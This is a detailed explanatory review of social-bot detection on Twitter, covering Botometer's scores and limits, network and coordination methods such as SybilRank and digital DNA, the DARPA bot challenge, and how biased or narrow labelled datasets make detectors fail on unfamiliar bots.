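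BotometerLite and the full Botometer disagreed quite often about which accounts were more bot-like. The correlation between their rankings of 100,000 random accounts was 0.60. The team recommends the full version when its slower speed is acceptable.

### How the makers say to read a score

*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide for social scientists, advises against drawing conclusions from a single account's score. A score describes only the most recent posts and can change a lot. In one example from the guide, the score of an account that tweeted about 16 times a week kept fluctuating over 14 months. Scores from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable, and neither are the English-language and language-independent scores.

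They recommend comparing groups instead, for example by checking whether accounts that tweet about one topic score higher overall than accounts that tweet about another. If a study has to sort accounts into bots and humans, they suggest labelling some of its accounts by hand and choosing the threshold that works best on those, or at least repeating the analysis with several thresholds.

The choice of threshold can change which topic appears to attract the most bot activity. One comparison used 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple. With a threshold of 0.7, Apple had the largest share, because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

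Yang and colleagues reconcile the two results by saying that the cryptocurrency discussions showed more automated activity, while Apple attracted more "highly automated" accounts. This explanation treats the score as a degree of automation, which seems inconsistent with their earlier warning that a score of 0.7 does not mean an account is 70% bot. A score near 1 could also mean that the account closely resembles a familiar kind of bot.

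The guide gives the example of a score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, which it takes to mean that 90% of accounts with that score or higher are bots. (In the 2019 formula, the CAP applied to accounts with exactly that score.) It then says that a threshold of 0.96 gives "a false positive rate of 10%", but that 10% is the share of flagged accounts that are human. The false positive rate is the share of all human accounts that are flagged. At the assumed prevalence of 15%, 1,000 accounts would include 150 bots and 850 humans. Even if the detector caught all 150 bots, it would flag about 17 humans, a false positive rate of 2%, rather than the 85 a researcher would expect from the guide's 10%.

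*Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* (2024), a later review by Botometer's makers, says that the best approach for accounts unlike those in Botometer's training data is still to label bots and humans from the discussion being studied and train a new classifier on them. Most social scientists who chose Botometer for its convenience will not want to do this extra work.

Yang and colleagues also ask people not to use Botometer to discredit opponents by calling them bots, since it can be wrong about any individual account.

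Botometer often gave the public no clear answer. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed the tool's logs from September 2020 to June 2023, excluding bulk requests, which mostly come from researchers and developers. Ordinary users had checked 834,749 accounts. About 32% of these scored 0.2 or less, which people conventionally read as human, and about 17% scored 0.8 or more, which they read as a bot. The other half fell in between. Elon Musk's account, which 217 people checked in one day in August 2022, scored 0.30 when first checked.

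### What state Botometer is in now

Botometer stopped scoring accounts live in the summer of 2023, after Twitter restricted access to its API. Elmas found that the public was making about 520 checks a day in June and none by early July. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), which runs the tool, brought it back in 2024 as Botometer X. According to OSoMe's notes to the software package, *Botometer X Python API*, the new service is in "archival mode". Botometer X looks up scores that the team calculated from data collected before June 2023.

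If the teacher opened her account in 2015, Botometer X may therefore have a score for her, but it would be based on what she posted in 2023 or earlier. If she joined in 2025, it has no score for her. According to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*, the service can also calculate a new score from data that the user supplies, but the user has to get the teacher's recent posts from X separately.

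## How are bots found by comparing accounts with each other?

Botometer scores each account separately, so an operator can avoid a high score by making every bot look like an ordinary person. But someone who runs hundreds of bots usually wants them all to do the same thing, such as retweet one politician, and researchers can see this if they compare the accounts. Several teams began building detectors on this idea in 2012 and 2013. In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci (2020) sorted 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that 2018 was the first year in which more new detectors examined groups than single accounts.

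### Bots that pass one at a time

During a mayoral election in Rome, one candidate hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The bots posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations. Dozens of people replied to the quotations and never got an answer. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all the bots retweeted him within minutes.

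In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) called accounts like these "social spambots" and tested how well Twitter, people and existing detectors recognised them. They used 991 bots from Rome, 3,457 that promoted a phone app for hiring artists, and 464 that advertised Amazon products between harmless tweets. For comparison, they gathered several groups of cruder spambots, 3,351 fake followers they had bought, and 3,474 people who had answered a question sent to them on Twitter.

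Twitter had had years to notice the social spambots, but it had suspended only 4.6% of the Rome bots, 3.8% of the app promoters and none of the Amazon advertisers, compared with 73.5% of the fake followers. Cresci's survey summarises this as 5% of newer bots removed against 60% of older ones, though most of those older bots are the fake followers. Twitter had suspended only 17% of the 1,100 older spambots in the same test. Suspensions are also an imperfect measure of detection, since Twitter may recognise a bot and leave it alone.

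For the human test, 247 paid workers who used Twitter judged the accounts, with at least three workers per account and the majority deciding. They recognised 91% of the older spambots and 92% of the real people, but only 328 of 1,393 social spambots (24%). This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted only workers who got at least 70% of a set of hidden test questions right. Those questions were largely about older spambots and real people, so the results left out workers who were bad at recognising them.

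The researchers then ran five detectors on the Rome and Amazon bots, mixed with real accounts. BotOrNot is the early version of Botometer.

| Detector | What it examines | Recall, Rome bots | Recall, Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | Single accounts | 21% | 95% |
| A 2013 classifier for evolving spambots | Single accounts | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering, mostly by the text of tweets | Groups | 36% | 31% |
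| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | Groups | 94% | 94% |
| Digital DNA | Groups | 97% | 86% |

Both single-account detectors missed most of the Rome bots. But BotOrNot found nearly all the Amazon bots, so single-account detectors can sometimes catch well-disguised bots. Comparing accounts did not always work either. Clustering accounts by text failed because the bots posted quotations and retweets that read like anyone else's. The other clustering method originally put every account into a single cluster, and it worked only after Cresci and colleagues replaced part of it.

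The test also favours group methods because of how the bots were labelled. Cresci and colleagues had identified the social spambots by comparing each account's tweets with those of all the others, so a bot that resembled no other bot was unlikely to be labelled. This made detection by resemblance easier than it would have been elsewhere.

### Spreading trust through a network

SybilRank ignores what accounts post and looks only at who is friends with whom. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed it for networks where friendship is mutual, as on Facebook. It works in four steps:

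1. Staff check a few accounts by hand in each part of the network. They divide a fixed amount of "trust" equally among the ones that belong to real people.
2. In each round, every account gives away all its trust in equal shares to its friends, and receives a share from each of them.
3. The program stops after a small number of rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts.
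4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Those at the bottom are the most suspicious.

If d(u) is the number of friends that account u has, the trust of account v after round i is

T_i(v) = the sum, over all friends u of v, of T_{i−1}(u) / d(u)

Trust can reach the fake accounts only through their friendships with real people. If there are few of these friendships, little trust gets through before the program stops. Cao and colleagues give an example with five real accounts and four fakes, in which two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the real accounts still hold 550 of the 648 units. After more than 50 rounds, each account's share would depend only on how many friends it had, so the program has to stop early. It also has to start from real people in many parts of the network, or it would rank a remote community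 of real people among the fakes.

Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Judging by samples the researchers checked by hand, nearly all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Among accounts ranked higher, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. These figures measure precision. The researchers also estimated how many fakes SybilRank had missed, but Tuenti's confidentiality rules kept them from publishing the number.

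SybilRank fails when fakes befriend real people, as the bots in Boshmaf and colleagues' Facebook experiment did. It works better when fakes are linked to each other, though it does not depend on this. Many fakes at Tuenti were linked to each other, and because people could join only by invitation, nearly every fake was linked to the account that had invited it. On the Chinese network Renren, where anyone could join, a study found that 70% of the fakes it detected had no links to other fakes. SybilRank is also a poor fit for Twitter, because following someone there does not require their consent, and the Rome bots had far more real followers than SybilRank's assumption allows.

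Later methods try to deal with this. Íntegro first predicts which real users are likely to accept a stranger's request, then gives their friendships less weight when it spreads trust through the network. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. SybilEdge, described in *Friend or Faux* (2020), looks at whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. On Facebook, it had an AUC above 0.9 for new users who had sent only a few requests. Outside researchers could not use this method because only the platform can see declined requests.

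### Digital DNA

The digital DNA method compares accounts using only a list of what each one did, in order. In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) turn each action into a letter: A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. An account's history becomes a string of up to 3,200 letters, and a program can search the strings for shared stretches, as biologists do with DNA.

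Here are five invented accounts with ten actions each:

| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | CATTATTACT |
| 2 | AAATTATTAA |
| 3 | TATTATTATC |
| 4 | ACCATACTCA |
| 5 | TCATCCAAAC |

The program looks for the longest unbroken stretch of letters that at least two accounts share, then at least three, and so on. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 all contain ATTATTA, so the longest shared stretch is seven letters for both two and three accounts. For four or five accounts it is two letters, such as AT. The length drops sharply after the third account, so the program labels accounts 1 to 3 as bots and the other two as human. If people chose among the three actions at random, with equal chances, two strings of ten letters would share a stretch of seven less than 1% of the time.

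With thousands of accounts, the program plots these lengths as a curve, smooths it and cuts at the steepest drop. In a mix of the Rome bots and about as many real accounts, this caught 963 of the 991 bots and flagged 18 humans. With the Amazon bots, it caught 398 of 464 and flagged no humans. The rule needs no labelled data, but every curve has a steepest drop somewhere, so a program that always cuts there will flag some accounts even in a group made up entirely of people. Cresci and colleagues also tested groups of 5,000 accounts in which only 1% to 10% were bots, and the method did worse the rarer the bots were.

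An operator might try to escape detection by shuffling each bot's actions. When Cresci and colleagues simulated this, the shared stretches became shorter but were still much longer than those of real people, because the bots mostly did one thing while the real accounts used all three actions about equally. So digital DNA partly detects repetitive behavior, which people can also show. The retired teacher's scheduled articles would produce long rows of A's, as would those of any other supporter who used a scheduling service in the same way.

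### Coordination networks

A third approach links accounts that share the same things at about the same time. Two accounts that share the same twenty obscure links within a minute of each other are probably not acting independently, whereas many unconnected people may share a popular news story on the same day. Cao, Yang and colleagues developed SynchroTrap with Facebook engineers. It looks for accounts that repeatedly perform the same action within the same window of time (*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, 2014). The right window depends on the action. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) mentions a study that linked accounts only if they retweeted a tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

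Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this into a general recipe. A researcher starts with a guess about what independent people would be unlikely to do, and chooses a "trace" of it, such as shared images, retweets, hashtags or posting times. One of their cases was the Hong Kong protest movement, where the trace was images. They proceeded as follows:

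1. They dropped every account that had posted fewer than five tweets with images, since a couple of matches could be chance.
2. They listed which images each remaining account had posted, and treated slightly altered copies as the same image.
3. For each pair of accounts, they divided the number of images that both had posted by the number that either had posted. Two accounts with ten images each, six of them in common, would score 6/14, or 0.43.
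4. They kept the strongest 1% of the links and deleted the rest.
5. They treated any accounts that were still connected, directly or through others, as one group.

Three large groups emerged, with 315 accounts in total. One supported the protests and two opposed them.

Pacheco and colleagues adapted the method for other traces. With retweets, they gave less weight to popular tweets, because two accounts retweeting something that thousands of others also retweeted is weak evidence of coordination. To find people promoting cryptocurrencies together, they compared posting times in 30-minute windows and required at least eight posts per account. A shorter window would have missed some coordinated posts, and a day-long window would have produced many false matches. The prices of three coins rose after bursts of synchronised tweets in December 2017, but they acknowledge that they can't attribute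 a price change to the tweets.

Accounts can also be linked by usernames they have shared, because Twitter lets an account change its name and lets another account take the old one. In the logs of requests to Botometer, the researchers found 7,879 accounts that had shared names with others. One group of six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and apparently tried to raise money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. Looking at one of these accounts on a single day would not have revealed the sharing.

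The weakest part of the method is the choice of how many links to keep. Any set of accounts has a strongest 1% of links, even if no one coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues kept 1% in one case and 0.5% in two others, and checked samples of the resulting groups by hand. They chose strict cut-offs to reduce the number of independent people they flagged, so they probably missed some coordinated accounts. They suggest shuffling the data many times to see how strong a link can arise by chance, but had not yet done so. Until someone does this for a given data set, the size of the groups depends partly on the researcher's cut-off, so it is a poor basis for counting coordinated accounts.

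### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks combine the two approaches by using both an account's own features and its connections. Each account starts as a list of numbers describing its profile and posts. Each layer of the network blends an account's list with the lists of the accounts it is connected to. After two layers, the list also reflects accounts two steps away, such as friends of friends. A final step converts the list into a bot score. Training adjusts the blending until the scores for labelled accounts match their labels as closely as possible. The teacher's score would depend partly on whom she follows and what those people post.

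This requires labelled accounts together with their connections, which older collections mostly lacked. Researchers now commonly use two Twitter collections. According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), TwiBot-20 covers 229,573 users and roughly 33 million tweets, and TwiBot-22 has nearly a million labelled accounts.

Unlike SybilRank, a graph neural network does not have to assume that fakes have few links to real people, because it can learn from labelled examples how bots connect. But like Botometer, it depends on those examples and may not recognise bots that connect in a new way. Blending each account's characteristics with its neighbours' can also make a bot that follows many real people look more human, and a real person with many bot followers look more like a bot. The network also needs far more data per account than digital DNA, and outside researchers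 have found such data hard to get since Twitter restricted its API in 2023.

### The DARPA challenge

In most tests of detectors, nobody knows for certain which accounts are bots. The organisers did know in a competition held in early 2015 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They used data from an earlier contest in which teams had released bots on Twitter to argue with opponents of vaccination, and the identities of the bots' operators were on record. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams searched for 39 of these bots among 7,038 accounts, or about one in 180, without knowing how many there were.

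The organisers replayed the data to the teams over four weeks. Each team submitted one guess at a time and immediately learned whether it was right. A team gained a point for each bot it found, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess, and gained a point for each day left after it had found all the bots.

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
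| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

None of the top three teams relied on a program alone. Sentimetrix, a company that analyses opinion in text, found its first four bots by checking suspicious accounts by hand for clues such as clumsy machine-written grammar, or a photo of an older bearded man on an account called MaryJones17. It then searched for accounts that resembled those four or were connected to them, and found 25 more. These 29 confirmed bots gave it enough examples to train a classifier, which found the last ten. The Southern California team also began with four bots and looked for accounts that were unlike most others but similar to each other. Both teams assumed that nobody builds bots one by one, and that bots made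 by the same program would share some of its settings.

The Indiana team, which included several of Botometer's makers, later measured how much the accounts' features differed. The bots were much more similar to each other than to the humans, and they fell into two types, one for each of the two teams that had designed them. This supports comparing accounts to find bots, although no team found the existing network methods for catching sybils useful.

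The results are impressive given how rare the bots were, but the teams had help that a researcher in the field would not have. They knew the bots' topic and opinion in advance, and immediate feedback let them confirm each bot and use it to find the next. In an ordinary election study, no one can confirm a researcher's judgment about whether a suspicious cluster consists of bots.

### When people act together

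Detecting coordination is not enough to identify bots, because a group of accounts that behave alike may consist of bots, paid people or volunteers. Pacheco and colleagues ran versions of Botometer on the coordinated accounts from three of their cases. These accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores, but in two cases most had scores typical of humans. Some of these may have been bots that Botometer missed. The researchers conclude that detecting bots is not enough to detect coordinated campaigns.

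Their largest group from the 2018 US midterm elections shows how hard such a cluster can be to interpret. On one day in October, 404 accounts posted identical sequences of hashtags. All were using Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a tweet on a user's behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but an app of this kind posts from the accounts of people who support its cause. Under a definition based on automation alone, these accounts would be bots or cyborgs for as long as they used the app, but someone looking for fake voters would have to exclude them.

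Fans who promote a singer's new release and activists who agree on a hashtag can produce the same pattern as a group of bots without any software. Cresci lists such highly coordinated people among the unsolved problems of group detection, along with small groups of bots that coordinate only loosely and so leave too little evidence. In 2020, he wrote that nobody had proposed a computational way to tell authentic from inauthentic coordination. He recommends measuring how coordinated a set of accounts is, instead of labelling each one as a bot or a human.

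That avoids a false label, but it doesn't show who is behind the accounts. If fifty members of the teacher's party set their scheduling services to share each new article as soon as it appeared, a coordination network would link all fifty. The network would look much the same if one person had invented all fifty members. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the sign-in records that platforms hold or replies from the people themselves.

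## Who decides which accounts are bots, and do test results carry over?

Outside researchers rarely see sign-in records, and operators seldom answer questions, so someone has to use other evidence to label which accounts in the training data are bots. A detector's published accuracy measures how often it agrees with those labels. If the labels are wrong, or cover only a few unusual kinds of bot, a detector can score well in tests and still fail on the accounts in a real election.

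### How accounts get their labels

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined eleven widely used collections of labelled accounts. They found 58 papers that relied on at least one of them. The makers of these collections had labelled accounts for reasons such as these:

| Why the account got its label | Label | What can go wrong |
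|---|---|---|
| It contacted a decoy account (a honeypot) | Bot | A person who spams by hand gets caught, and a bot that ignores strangers does not |
| A vendor sold it as a follower | Bot | The buyer knows that the account is fake, but not whether software runs it |
| It posted links from a public blacklist | Bot | The rule also catches careless people and hacked accounts |
| Its profile declares that it is a bot | Bot | Openly labelled bots may look nothing like bots in disguise |
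| It belongs to a verified celebrity | Human | Celebrities don't tweet like other people, and some use automation |
| Its owner answered a question or passed a CAPTCHA | Human | People who respond may differ from people who don't |
| Annotators judged its profile | Either | Annotators miss convincing bots and suspect unusual people |

The honeypot collection is the oldest of the eleven. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee gathered it on Twitter over about eight months from December 2009. They called the accounts that approached their decoys "content polluters", a term that describes the accounts' behavior without specifying whether software or a person controlled them. Later researchers treated them as bots. According to *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, Botometer's first three versions were trained on them.

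Labelling accounts by hand avoids some of these problems, but the labels depend on what the annotators look for. For *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, four undergraduates spent a month on 3,535 accounts and labelled 1,525 of them as bots. They saw each account's profile, posting rate and creation date, along with the apps it had tweeted from, and they discussed their disagreements. All four agreed on between 81% and 96% of the accounts, depending on how popular the accounts were. Even pairs of Varol's annotators had agreed only 75% of the time. The students' labels matched those of BotOrNot, the early version of Botometer, on only 43% to 59% of accounts.

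The researchers concluded that BotOrNot was inaccurate and kept the students' labels. But part of the gap probably comes from how the students defined a bot. They counted any account that consistently used automation, including CNN, BBC World and National Geographic, whereas BotOrNot was trained on spam accounts caught by honeypots. The students would probably have labelled the retired teacher a bot too, because her scheduling service would have appeared in the list of apps. An annotator who saw only her photograph and evening replies would probably have labelled her human.

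### How well people recognise bots

Even annotators who agree on a definition can be wrong about an account. In Cresci's 2017 test, paid workers recognised only 24% of the social spambots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could report accounts they suspected of being bots. Of the 305 accounts, 80 were bots. Participants reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots. Among accounts with a single report, 47% were bots, compared with about 60% of those with two or more. Requiring several people to agree makes a "bot" label more trustworthy, but it doesn't help find the 38 bots that nobody reported.

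Hays and colleagues cite two experiments from 2021, one by Wischnewski and colleagues and one by Yan and colleagues, as evidence that people are biased towards mistaking accounts they disagree with politically for bots. This fits Elmas's observation that "you're a bot" is a common accusation in online arguments. The bias is a problem for anyone who hires annotators to label political accounts. Suppose most of the annotators support one party, and they mistake 5% of that party's real supporters for bots but 15% of the other party's. A detector trained on their labels may learn to associate the other party's slogans and contacts with bots. A study that uses the detector could then find more bots on that side even if both sides had the same number.

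Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, studied what people believe about bots and whether seeing bots changes those beliefs. They recruited 964 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bots, without learning whether their answers were right. About a third of the participants saw a mixture of political and other profiles, in either an easy or a hard version. The rest saw only political profiles, half of which had ambiguous Botometer scores.

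Before the task, participants estimated on average that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots; afterwards, they estimated 37.8%. Their confidence in their own ability to recognise bots fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Initial confidence explained only about 1% of the differences in accuracy, and people whose confidence rose during the task did slightly worse than the others. Participants also thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves. In the group that saw only political profiles, the share who wanted much stricter rules for bots rose from 27% to 39%.

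Yan and colleagues call the participants' 31.9% an overestimate, because Twitter had estimated 5%, Varol's group 9–15% and Elon Musk 20%. Nobody knows the true share, and the question was about social media in general rather than Twitter, but the share would have to be surprisingly high for the participants to be right. The rise to 37.8% is harder to interpret. Half of the profiles participants saw were bots, and some participants may have generalised from that. The study also had no control group, so asking the question twice may itself have changed some answers.

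The labels in this experiment were also uncertain. The researchers chose the profiles using Botometer scores and their own judgement, then checked the labels against the majority answer of a politically balanced group of participants. A bot that fools most people would have failed that check, so the task probably left out the best-disguised bots.

In October 2026, the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua used the study in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none") to help explain why so many people believed an unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said the story supported a comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real.

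Yan and colleagues warn that detectors can learn annotators' biases from the labels they are trained on. Labels can mislead a detector even when they are all correct.

### The word "earthquake"

The collection from Cresci's 2017 test contains 10,894 bots and 3,474 people, so labeling every account a bot would be 76% accurate. The best published detector for this collection, a neural network that analyzes tweets, classifies the accounts almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues reached 98% accuracy with a single-rule decision tree, which labels an account human if it has tweeted the word "earthquake" and a bot otherwise.

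Hays and colleagues had not told the program to look for the word "earthquake". It was selected during training because no other word separated the two groups as well. When the researchers looked up some of the human accounts on Twitter, they found that the owners had tweeted about an earthquake and that an automated account had replied to ask for details. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that the accounts came from an earlier project that collected reports of natural disasters from people on Twitter. Anyone who had answered such a question was evidently a person, so these accounts were a convenient sample of humans for the bot study. The labels were therefore probably right, but the way these people were chosen gave them all something in common that had nothing to do with being human.

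Hays and colleagues found similar clues in other datasets. In the honeypot collection, a decision tree that asked at most two questions about each account was 91% accurate, largely because it used the account's creation date. Twitter suspends many spam accounts quickly, so few of the spammers that approached the decoys had joined more than a month before the study began. In TwiBot-20, a newer collection, checking whether Twitter had verified the account was enough for 82% accuracy. Its creators gathered accounts by starting with well-known users and tracing their connections, and they labelled every verified account human without asking the annotators.

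Hays and colleagues limited their decision trees to four levels of questions and gave them only the kinds of information that the best published detector for each collection had used. The trees came within ten percentage points of the published accuracy on all but one of the collections where a comparison was possible. That collection's makers had identified the bots by the timing of their retweets, and Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data.

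### Do the rules work on other collections?

If a simple rule works because bots really differ from people in a simple way, it should also work on accounts from other collections. Hays and colleagues tested this by training random forests on one collection and testing them on each of the others. They used only numbers that nearly all the collections contain: how many followers an account has, how many accounts it follows, how often it has tweeted and how many Twitter lists include it. Most of the forests did no better than guessing on other collections, and some did worse. That can happen if the bots in one collection tweet constantly and those in another hardly tweet at all. The results were similar when the researchers used all the features that the training and test collections shared.

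They then trained forests on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. The table compares the results with those of the simple trees, each trained and tested on a single collection. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bots and the share of humans that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5 however many bots there are.

| Collection | Levels of questions in the simple tree | Balanced accuracy of the tree | Balanced accuracy of a forest trained on the other collections |
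|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci 2017 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Cresci 2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Midterm 2018 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Yang 2013 (blacklisted links) | 4 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Caverlee 2011 (honeypots) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Stock 2018 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Botometer feedback 2019 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| RTbust 2019 (retweet timing) | 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gilani 2017 (four students) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

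Hays and colleagues say the three results at the top are good because the collections share accounts or their makers used similar methods. The two Cresci collections, for instance, contain the same bought followers.

If detecting bots were easy, a simple rule from one collection would work on the others, and if it were hard, a simple rule would fail even on its own collection. The simple rules work only on their own collections, which suggests that they depend on how someone gathered those accounts. A complicated detector can use the same clues, and this is much harder to notice. Botometer's versions 3 and 4 were both trained on Cresci's 2017 accounts. Its features do not include particular words, so it probably did not learn about earthquakes, but with more than a thousand features it may well have learned something equally irrelevant about the same people.

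Collections of bots may differ because they contain different kinds of bot, but Hays and colleagues found that collections of the same kind also differ. One question was enough to tell with 97% accuracy which of two collections a fake follower came from. Among seven collections of spammers, a tree with at most four levels of questions was also 97% accurate, partly because the bots from the Rome election tweeted in Italian and most of those that advertised pornography had liked several tweets. Version 4 of Botometer has a separate forest for each kind of bot, because a rule for spammers cannot be expected to find fake followers. Even so, a forest trained on one vendor's fake followers may not recognise another vendor's.

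### Leaving out one botnet

Five years earlier, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues had run a similar test with far more bots in *LOBO* (2018). They gathered over 1.5 million accounts in more than 20 groups, many of them botnets, meaning bots controlled by one operator. One group of over 350,000 accounts tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. For comparison, the researchers collected real people's accounts by starting with one they knew was genuine and following chains of accounts from there, assuming that people rarely follow bots. That assumption is doubtful, since the Rome bots had thousands of real followers, but the researchers checked the first link of each chain by hand.

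The best classifier in one study was 97.8% accurate when its training data included examples from every group of bots. The researchers then ran a test they called "leave one botnet out", in which they removed one group at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that group. On average, it recognised only 55% of the bots in the missing group. Because some groups were hundreds of times larger than others, the researchers repeated the test with 500 accounts from each of the larger groups, and the average was 58%.

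The 55% is a recall, since the test set contained only bots. Echeverría and colleagues call it almost as bad as random, which is too harsh because the recall of random guessing depends on how often it guesses "bot". A program that labels every account a bot would score 100%. The original classifier flagged only about 1% of real people, and if that rate stayed roughly the same, a detector that catches 55% of unfamiliar bots is still useful, though much worse than 97.8% suggests.

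Results for individual groups of bots also varied widely around the average. In the second test, the classifier recognised 98% of the "bursty" bots, which sent a few tweets with links to blacklisted sites immediately after joining and then fell silent. It recognised only 0.7% of one group of Cresci's social spambots. Echeverría and colleagues describe these as the bots that retweeted the candidate in Rome, although the group's size and number match the bots that promoted a phone app. A researcher who finds a new botnet cannot know in advance how well the classifier will recognise it.

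Adding a few examples to the training data often helped a lot. With eight of those spambots added, the classifier recognised 72% of the rest, and with 32 it recognised 95%. But for bots caught with honeypots, recall rose only from 80% to 84%, even after 256 examples. These accounts had little in common beyond having approached a decoy, and many resembled real users. So labelling a few dozen accounts may well be worthwhile if a researcher suspects a single botnet, but it probably won't help much with a miscellaneous set of suspicious accounts.

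### The replies

Cresci and colleagues agree with Hays and colleagues that detectors struggle with unfamiliar bots, and point out that they and others had been saying so for years. But they object to most of the rest of Hays and colleagues' argument.

They call the earthquake tree a textbook case of leakage, which means training a classifier on information it would not have in real use. Someone looking for unknown bots would not know that all the humans had tweeted about an earthquake. They also consider it unfair to compare a tree tailored to one collection with detectors meant for general use.

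Hays and colleagues acknowledge that the earthquake tree would be useless as a detector. The problem it reveals is in the collection, where the word "earthquake" in the tweets can be used to predict the labels. The training program found the word without help, so any detector that reads the tweets can find it too. A high score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises bots, however sophisticated the detector is.

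Cresci and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the test covers only supervised detectors, which learn from labels. Methods such as digital DNA need no labels for training, so a clue in the labels can't mislead them in the same way. Researchers still need labelled accounts to measure how well these methods work, and those accounts usually come from the same collections.

Their most important argument is that nobody could have avoided the problem. Bots usually belong to botnets, and bots that one operator built for one purpose will share some peculiarity. Every collection of them will therefore look narrow and easy to separate, however carefully its makers worked. Avoiding this would require a random sample of all existing bots, which researchers can't get as long as they don't know how many botnets there are and operators are trying to stay hidden.

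This explains much of what Hays and colleagues found about bots, including how easily the seven groups of spammers can be told apart. It doesn't explain their findings about people, because people don't belong to botnets. The earthquake and the verified badges were peculiarities of the human accounts. When Hays and colleagues mixed the human accounts from six collections, a decision tree identified which collection each account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with less than 0.17 for guessing. The collections' makers could have prevented some of these differences by choosing the people differently.

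Instead of sampling bots directly, researchers can draw a random sample of accounts and have people label them, much as Varol's group did. This avoids the peculiarities of any one botnet, but it relies entirely on the annotators, who may miss most of the well-disguised bots.

Cresci and colleagues also reject the conclusion that research on bots is worthless. They mention studies whose suspected bots largely matched accounts that platforms later removed independently. This is useful evidence because platforms have information that researchers don't, but it applies to those campaigns rather than to detectors in general.

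The makers of Botometer reported the transfer problem before Hays and colleagues did, and tried to address it by using specialised forests and choosing training data more carefully. In *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, they attribute the remaining difficulty to a shortage of representative labelled data, because new kinds of bots keep appearing and labelling enough of them by hand is "overwhelmingly expensive". They suggest using coordinated accounts as new training examples, as they did in version 4 with a collection of accounts that tweeted about stocks. This is cheaper than hiring annotators, but any volunteers or fans among those accounts would be labelled as bots in the training data.

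### Newer collections and methods

By 2026, detectors were doing better on unfamiliar collections, but the collections had improved much less. The makers of TwiBot-22 could not label its million accounts by hand, so they combined eight hand-made rules with the outputs of seven existing classifiers, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025). They estimated that these labels were more accurate than those of TwiBot-20. But a new detector that scores well on TwiBot-22 has partly learned to reproduce the outputs of older detectors, and if all of those miss a certain kind of bot, the labels will miss it too. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) also labelled its accounts automatically, and reports that the labels are about as accurate as those of hired workers but may miss some bots.

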